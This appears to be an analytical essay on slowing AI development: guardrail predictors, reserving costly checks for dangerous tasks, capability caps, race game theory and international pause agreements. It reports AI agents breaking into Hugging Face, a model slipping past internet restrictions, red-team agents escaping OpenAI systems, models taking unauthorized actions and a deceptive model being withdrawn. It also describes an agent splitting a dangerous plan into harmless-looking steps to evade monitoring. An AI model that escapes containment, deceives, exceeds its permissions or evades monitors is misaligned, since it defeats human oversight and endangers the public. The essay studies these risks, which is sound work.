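A predictor can become an agent with very little extra software. A user could ask it what a skilled hacker would do next, have a program carry out the answer, then report the result and ask again. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this danger and the risk that people could ask the predictor for help with a bioweapon. They suggested using another copy of Scientist AI to block harmful requests and answers.

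LawZero also wants to use the guardrail to check other companies' agents. Suppose an agent proposes to install a software update. The guardrail estimates the chance that the update will cause serious harm, and blocks the update if that chance is above a chosen limit. To make the estimate, it averages over the plausible explanations of how the software works instead of relying on one. If two explanations are equally likely, and the update has a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm under one and none under the other, the estimate is 5 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the guardrail would block the update. An overconfident AI might have relied on the harmless explanation alone and approved the update.

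However, someone who stole the predictor could remove the guardrail and keep the rest. Bengio also says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies, and a predictor that capable would be very valuable to anyone who wanted to turn it into an agent. The 2025 paper's short-term plan was to adapt existing language models, which is cheaper but brings back the imitation that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

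LawZero expects the wider system to act sometimes, with separate code handling actions such as searching or using tools (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). People could inspect this code, which is an advantage over an agent whose plans are hidden in a neural network. But the proof doesn't cover the resulting agent, even though the system is most useful when it can act.

Science may need agents less than other work does. Scientist AI could list the theories that fit the evidence and suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between them. People could then run the experiment. If it takes a month, spending a day on human review of the plan adds only about 3 percent to the time.

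Bengio and colleagues don't expect predictors to replace agents forever. They want to use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how, partly because people might need one to defend themselves against a rogue system. Their plan therefore postpones the dangerous stage and tries to make it safer. It would avoid the stage only if the research showed that no such agent could be safe and everyone agreed not to build one.

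### Reserving expensive systems for dangerous tasks

A company that puts every action through slow, expensive checks may lose its customers to one that doesn't. The company could instead reserve these checks for the few tasks that might lead to a catastrophe. If these tasks make up 0.1 percent of the total, and doing them safely costs 100 times as much, the company's total costs rise by only about 10 percent. If they make up 1 percent, its costs roughly double.

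For dangerous tasks, such as training a new frontier model or changing the software that monitors agents, the company might use a model that is easier to monitor, or have several independent systems check each step. Companies could also reorganise their work so that fewer tasks are dangerous. They already do this with money, since only a few employees can make payments from the company's bank account and the rest have to ask them.

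The hard part is sorting the tasks correctly. Suppose agents do 1,000 dangerous tasks a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the expensive system would make each task 100 times safer. If every dangerous task goes to the expensive system, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. If the company misses 5 percent of the dangerous tasks, the chance is 5.8 percent, and the missed tasks account for more than 80 percent of the remaining risk.

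Some dangerous tasks will look harmless. OpenAI had supposedly isolated its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, so someone sorting tasks by how much damage they could do might have put that test in the low-damage category. An agent could also split a dangerous plan into many ordinary-looking steps.

Still, this approach answers much of the objection that safe systems are too expensive to compete. It works best while ordinary agents are dangerous only when people give them dangerous work. It can't avoid a later stage in which an agent might try to seize control even during a routine task, such as booking a holiday.

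### Capping general capability

Another option is to stop AI from becoming much more intelligent while people find more uses for existing AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series.

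A cap on AI's intelligence would address a danger that alignment alone does not. Altman and Brockman think that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI. Similarly, a child who inherits a company can't really supervise its managers, even if they are honest. A cap would also mean giving up whatever only a more intelligent AI could provide, which might include a cure for ageing.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Such a limit only delays a dangerous level of capability, whereas a cap below that level prevents AI from reaching it for as long as the cap lasts.

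Enforcing a cap requires a way to measure an AI's intelligence. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text outside its training data. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on its own code, and a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

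Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading its chain of thought. Nobody can tell in advance which abilities will come with which score, so a safe limit would need a generous margin.

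Perplexity also fails to reflect many gains in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer. A cap on perplexity alone would have allowed almost all of that progress.

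Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and several others. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and a small improvement near it could bring a large jump in ability. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other tests. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

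Mowshowitz thinks that most alternatives to handing control to AI would collapse or be even worse, and that the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He discusses the researcher Boaz Barak's proposal to use aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. Like a long pause, a cap would also become harder to enforce, even within one country, as developers learned to do more with less hardware.

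A cap would not remove all risk, because people would keep finding new uses for AI, including harmful ones. If the risk of catastrophe at the capped level were 0.5 percent a year, it would add up to about 10 percent over 20 years. Better defences or a lower cap could reduce the annual risk.

OpenAI intends to raise its limits, so they would only delay the dangerous stage until developers had better safeguards. This is more sensible than waiting for a fixed date if the tests of those safeguards are reliable. A permanent cap could avoid the stage altogether, but only if it were low enough and no capable developer ever broke it.

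## What can one developer or one country gain by slowing down alone?

A developer or country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a while and still finish first. It can use that time to make its own AI safer. How much time it has depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly its rivals can catch up.

### Burning a lead and dropping out

A company that is six months ahead can spend those months testing its newest model instead of building the next one, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this without its rivals' cooperation and without anyone creating a powerful new body to control AI.

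The main drawback is that leads are usually short. A company could race first to build up a longer lead, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Suppose a company makes 18 months of progress in 12 and plans to use the six months it has gained to work on safety. If its rivals speed up too, it has no lead to use for this, and everyone reaches the dangerous stage six months early.

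Dropping out of the race means slowing down or stopping even though others will take the lead. A company might do this because it considers the next step too dangerous, or because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will. It might also hope to take some pressure off its rivals. It could then put its staff and computers into safety research that everyone can use. But the companies that remain are still dangerous, and they may be the ones that cared least about safety.

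### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag only if the other will.

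In Carlsmith's example, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good each future would be, so suppose that each country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 60, a shared one at 80 and extinction at 0. If both rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values are then:

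| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country waits | You 72, rival 72 | You 24, rival 40 |
| Your country rushes | You 50, rival 30 | You 37, rival 35 |

If the rival waits, your country gets 72 by waiting and 50 by rushing. If the rival rushes, your country gets 24 by waiting and 37 by rushing. Each country therefore prefers to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, your country does better by waiting if it thinks the rival is at least 37 percent likely to wait too, so it needs some trust in the rival but not a lot.

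The incentives to wait could be even stronger. If two rushed projects were much more dangerous than one, with a 75 percent chance of extinction when both countries rushed, rushing would be worth only 20 to each. Each would then do better by waiting even if the other rushed.

Several beliefs can turn the game back into a race. One is that waiting won't help much. If waiting lowers the chance of extinction only to 45 percent, rather than to 10 percent, then when the rival waits, waiting is worth 44 to your country and rushing is worth 50. Another is that any future the rival has a say in would be terrible. If your country values a future the rival leads at 0 and a shared one at 50, it will rush whatever the rival does, even though it would prefer both waiting to both rushing, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

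A government that thinks rushing adds no danger is a harder problem. If it puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent whatever anyone does, it expects a payoff of 95 from rushing alone and 76 from a shared wait, so it would rush and see no reason to sign an agreement. A country may also rush just because it expects its rival to, and Carlsmith warns that this expectation can be self-fulfilling.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players will race however large the catastrophe might be. The loser would die along with the winner, so the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares finishing first with finishing second. For example, if the chance of extinction were 90 percent whoever won, finishing first would still be worth 10 and finishing second only 6. This explains well why fear alone may not stop a race that has already started.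 But the catastrophe doesn't cancel out when a country compares racing with a world in which nobody races, which is the comparison that matters in a stag hunt.

### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

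Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It will therefore hold back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would lower this to 60 percent. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

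More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of a disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. By the same arithmetic, one team dropping out of a five-way race would lower the risk only to 80 percent.

The risk also depends on how hard AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the maximum capability represents this relative difficulty. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk with two teams falls from 67 percent to 30 percent.

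The race is safer when the teams know less. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in the first example, so the risk is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. Two teams that know they are equally capable keep undercutting each other until almost no safety is left. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. Information probably does more harm when rivals are determined to race and more good when they are trying to hold back together.

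Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. This result is more hopeful than the preemption model's, though it depends on firms recognising that the risk is high.

There is a little experimental evidence too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A leader that pulls far ahead to gain time for safety work might therefore make its rivals more reckless. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis of a short, simple game in which an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it.

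### How long can a leader stop?

A leader can usually stop for longer than its lead suggests. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country four to eight months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a possible explanation. The rival advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

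In a simplified version, suppose the leader is 100 units ahead. The rival gains 3.4 units a month from its own research, and copying closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first it gains 16.4 units a month, so it is about six months behind. If the leader stops, the gap changes like this:

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 59 |
| 6 | 32 |
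| 9 | 13 |
| 12 | About 0 |

The rival closes 41 units of the gap in the first three months and only 13 in the last three. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial ratio of copying to the rival's own research.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked out what it implies. In Gan's full model, copying has to provide 81 percent of the rival's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. If a rival made all its progress through its own research at a steady speed, it would catch up in six months.

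A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the rival can through its own research. In Gan's model, matching that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power. But at that pace its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

Better security lets the leader pause for longer. In the model, if the leader halved the rate of copying, the rival would need nearly 15 months to catch up, and the longer pause would reduce the world's risk of catastrophe from 29 percent to 18 percent.

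### When one country's caution makes the world less safe

The 29 percent is the result of a 12-month pause by the leader at the start of takeoff, with its research computing power moved into safety. If both countries race at full speed, the risk is 80 percent. Gan tests several other rules for the leader while the rival keeps racing:

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe caused by leader's AI | Catastrophe caused by rival's AI | Total |
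|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Normal capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 16% | 57% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Using only older models for AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% |

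(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The last two rules make the world less safe than an unrestricted race when there is a rival. Without a rival, the cap would lower the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68 percent, so both rules look sensible to a government that considers only its own AI.

The reason is that both rules add most of their delay late in takeoff. The AI Futures Project likes them for this, but a leader that slows down late gives its rival time to reach the same very dangerous level. The world then has two sets of highly capable AI instead of one, and in Gan's model the rival learns about safety only half as fast as the leader normally does. An early pause avoids this because the rival spends most of the pause catching up to a level that is still fairly safe.

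Too much delay can also backfire. Under the 0.85 percent policy, the leader's AI becomes very safe, but takeoff lasts 47 months, and the rival's AI is dangerous for much of that time.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by using its own to stop the other's. If it can't, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. Sharing safety research is then much more valuable. If the rival adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk after the same pause would be 47 percent. All the figures are illustrative, since they build on the AI Futures Project's worked example, but they are still a good reason to check how any domestic rule would work if a rival ignored it.

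A single company has less room to slow down than a country does. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If copying were as important between companies as it is in the simplified example, a company three months ahead could stop for about six months.

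### What companies have done

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. Anthropic stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

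OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model got through a gap in its internet restrictions. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between machines and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). This is good evidence that even a short pause can make a company safer if it has specific problems to fix, but it doesn't show that 11 days can do much for alignment, which is harder to fix than network security.

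OpenAI also cancelled a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that Anthropic, which had the better model at the time, respond by holding back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. In a stag hunt, such a gesture could matter more than the delay itself, because it gives the other side a reason to expect cooperation.

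Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June, may be the clearest case of a developer giving up some of its lead by slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

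If the model Lifland reports is right, the delay itself will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The security work may matter more, because if it makes Anthropic's methods harder to steal, rivals will be slower to catch up by copying them. That would give Anthropic more time for any later slowdown.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In the first of the two essays, from September, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been helping to build better AI much faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

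The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work in-house with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but no company can take the other two alone.

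The November essay describes a "race to the top", in which Amodei thinks a single company can influence others by example. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell those companies why, and says the companies usually become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

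Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and so encourages others to join both races. If even the best company's precautions are far from adequate, the gain in safety does not justify encouraging the race to superintelligence. Amodei also says that a company can set an example from second place, though a less powerful one, and this weakens the case for staying ahead.

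Other critics think that companies shouldn't set the pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowdowns across the industry that outsiders could verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also released two new models three weeks before the essay. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

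Outside evaluators could solve part of this problem. But Mowshowitz reports that companies haven't given them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. The November essay calls for a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace. As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days.

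A law would remove the fear that a more careful company will lose to its American rivals. But the proposed wait is a milder version of the rule about older models, and in Gan's model that rule raised the world's risk when a foreign rival kept racing. A wait of two or three months would slow the leader much less than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested. It should therefore do less harm if the rival keeps racing, but it would also leave less time for safety research.

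## How long could an international agreement to slow down last?

A country that pauses alone has to start again before its rival catches up, which takes 12 months in Gan's model. Two countries that pause together can go on for longer, and that is most of the benefit. If both pause for 12 months and do safety research, the risk of catastrophe is 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. A joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to about 2 percent. (As before, these figures assume that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both. If it can't, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79 percent.)

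### What an agreement needs

The countries need a clear limit, such as a maximum number of chips or a level of capability that neither may pass. They also need ways to check on each other, and a response to cheating that works before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. They have to agree on how the pause will end, unless they want it to be permanent.

Advanced AI is fairly easy to monitor because it needs huge numbers of chips. Carlsmith lists existing arrangements that could play a part, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

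The most obvious response to cheating is for the other country to resume its own development. Carlsmith mentions a more drastic one, in which countries agree in advance to build data centres that are easy to attack if cooperation breaks down. Either response has to come before the secret project catches up. If the project needs ten months, inspectors find it after eight, and the other country takes three months to restart its research, the discovery comes a month too late.

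### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's model shows when two countries would rather keep an agreement than cheat. It gives each country a value for surviving, a value for controlling the future and a cost for developing AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one secretly advances and 40 percent if both race. The payoffs, before the cost of inspections, are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
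|---|---|---|
| Your country pauses | You 2.5, rival 2.5 | You 0.6, rival 3.2 |
| Your country advances | You 3.2, rival 0.6 | You 1.0, rival 1.0 |

If each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks it may instead be a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back as long as the other does too. In that case, cheating is less tempting and an agreement needs less checking.

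Inspections make cheating a gamble. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race, worth 1.0 to each. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. With a probability q of catching it in time, cheating is worth

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

Once q reaches 32 percent, cheating is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement. Inspectors can therefore deter a rational government even if they would probably miss a secret project. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for, even on the first day.

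Inspectors have only as long as the cheater needs to catch up, and this time shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. To have the same chance of catching it, inspectors have to work harder:

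| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

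Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the base case | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
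| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. The model stops applying after month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, because the planned restart would then come before a cheater could catch up. Cooperation doesn't necessarily fail at that point.

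According to the last two rows, countries that are nearly equal in the race could begin an agreement only if monitoring were much cheaper than in the base case. A follower with plenty of its own chips depends less on copying, so at the start of the pause it could catch up in 4.4 months.

### What Gan assumes

Gan didn't measure any of the main inputs. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The growth of computing power is an assumption, and Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument. The finding that the window shrinks follows from the growth of computing power during the pause, so it is much more reliable than any particular date.

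In the model, a temporary lead is also valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to disable its rival. If only finishing takeoff first mattered, a follower would gain much less by cheating. Gan finds that the leader would still finish first even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months to restart.

Monitoring deters cheating only if the threat to restart the race is believable. In the base case it is, because a country that catches a cheater gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. But if a race from the start of the pause had an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the takeoff model, the leader would do better to let its rival win. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and the threat becomes believable after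 about six months. Cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

Governments could avoid this problem by choosing a response other than racing, such as sanctions or an attack on the secret data centre, though attacking a nuclear power would carry serious dangers of its own.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It tells the story of Plan A, which the group recommends. In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI is about as good as top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

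Under the plan described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips and tracing existing ones through sales records and large data centres' heavy electricity use. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Companies would keep training AI there, and the two countries would raise a shared limit on capability at the same pace. During the pause, AIs would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them.

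Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, gives several reasons for not pausing longer. First, agreements break down. Russia and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals for decades, but their last treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will also make AI projects easier to hide, and other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, build up during a pause.

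Gan's results seem at first to rule out Plan A. Its five-year (60-month) pause is more than three times as long as the base case allows and almost twice as long as the most favourable case in the table. Plan A also aims for equal capability, which would make the pause even harder to sustain.

But in Gan's model the cheater secretly runs its normal research programme, whereas Plan A would leave a cheater with very few chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Gan's model has research speed rising with the square root of computing power, so a project with the other 1.5 percent would run at about 12 percent of full speed. If its stock of chips didn't grow, it would take about eight years to make a year's progress. With 4 percent of the chips it would take five years, which is the length of the pause, and with 10 percent only about three.

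The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement runs from 2029 to 2040, so even this estimate leaves little margin. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains quite uncertain about them.

Alexander says the agreement would work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each country would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare,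 so governments that waited for a crisis before starting would probably be too late.

An agreement could last longer if it limited the number of chips as well as their use. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to Plan A favors heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms keep improving. The contributor thinks this restriction alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Economic growth would be much slower than the growth promised in Plan A.

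### Where to set the limit

A level of AI that is safe in itself can still be a bad place to pause, because a cheater may be able to get from there to a dangerous level very quickly. In Gan's model, the second half of takeoff lasts only three months at full speed. If inspectors need six months to find a secret project, they can catch one that starts at the beginning of takeoff but will miss one that starts halfway through.

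The Iran nuclear deal addressed a similar problem by aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise set its limit based on how long a well-equipped cheater would need to reach dangerous capabilities. This "breakout time" is harder to estimate for AI because a better AI helps to build the next one, whereas enriching some uranium doesn't help anyone enrich the rest. Negotiators might therefore aim for two or three years in the hope of getting at least one.

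A limit this strict might be lower than the capabilities companies already have. Companies might then have to destroy the weights of their newest models, or governments might have to allow each company fewer chips. The limit would also need to fall if somebody published a much more efficient algorithm. These measures would be unpopular, and safety researchers would lose the help of the more capable AI that makes a late pause so useful. Plan A takes the opposite risk by pausing at a very high level of capability and relying on inspectors to find nearly all the chips.

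MIRI would stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty, which would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The treaty would restrict research as well as training. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most important research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. The treaty would allow medium-sized training runs, but inspectors would check that they used only approved methods.

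MIRI admits that with a long halt, people would lose some of the benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. But it considers racing towards superintelligence even more dangerous. The AI Futures Project discusses a similar halt under the name Plan S, and one of Plan A's authors says there that Plan S might even be better. Plan A's main attraction is that it makes use of the time before the agreement collapses.

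### How an agreement could do harm

Carlsmith worries most that an international agreement would concentrate power. A body strong enough to enforce limits everywhere might resemble a world government with a monopoly on force, and Carlsmith isn't sure people should want such a body even if it made AI much safer. Research under the agreement might also end up in a few places, controlled by a few officials.

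One reply is that two countries can inspect each other without creating a world government. Plan A also keeps AI development in the hands of several competing companies. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the US government would leave those companies in private hands, since it would have strong reasons to take them over if it believed superintelligence was coming. This seems plausible, and a few officials could then control the world's most capable AI for the whole pause. A race could also concentrate power, because the winner might have no rivals. MIRI accepts that its treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course creates more.

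Carlsmith's other main worry is that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. They clearly would if only the democracies kept their promises, but if both sides comply, it depends on the agreement's terms. A pause that freezes each country at its present level preserves the American lead, whereas Plan A's shared limit on capability gives it up. Alexander thinks this makes China more likely to agree, since a country losing a race should welcome a tie. Americans who consider a Chinese victory nearly as bad as extinction may reject Plan A for the same reason.

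A temporary pause could also become permanent. An OpenAI employee who supports slowing down, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, fears a bureaucracy that keeps inventing requirements nobody can meet. Humanity would then lose the benefits of superintelligence and still face every other danger. The record of arms control suggests the agreement is more likely to collapse early than to last forever. A fixed restart date guards against a permanent halt, and in Gan's model it discourages cheating near the end. But the date might arrive before anyone has solved alignment, so a safety test would be a better condition for restarting if both countries trusted it.

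Algorithms are the hardest thing to control. One critic of Plan A, commenting on its announcement, shares Bostrom's worry that dangerous AI might eventually run on ordinary hardware. Plan A mainly regulates large data centres and requires AI research to be public, so somebody might publish a method that makes this possible. The critic would make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge without permission.

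Other commenters reply that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90 percent of such progress depends on having a lot of computing power. One of the authors adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Secrecy might not even protect the agreement, because if American and Chinese officials both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret and inspectors counting chips wouldn't detect it. This is a strong reply to the proposal for secrecy, but it doesn't solve the original problem, which is that no agreement of this kind can last if superintelligence ever needs only a small number of chips.

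Carlsmith also lists harms such as backlash against badly run restrictions and the overhang that a pause can create. He still wants governments to build the ability to slow down, because they can decide later whether to use it. He accepts that these harms could sometimes make the available kinds of restraint a bad idea, even when the risk from misaligned AI is still significant.

### Where governments stand

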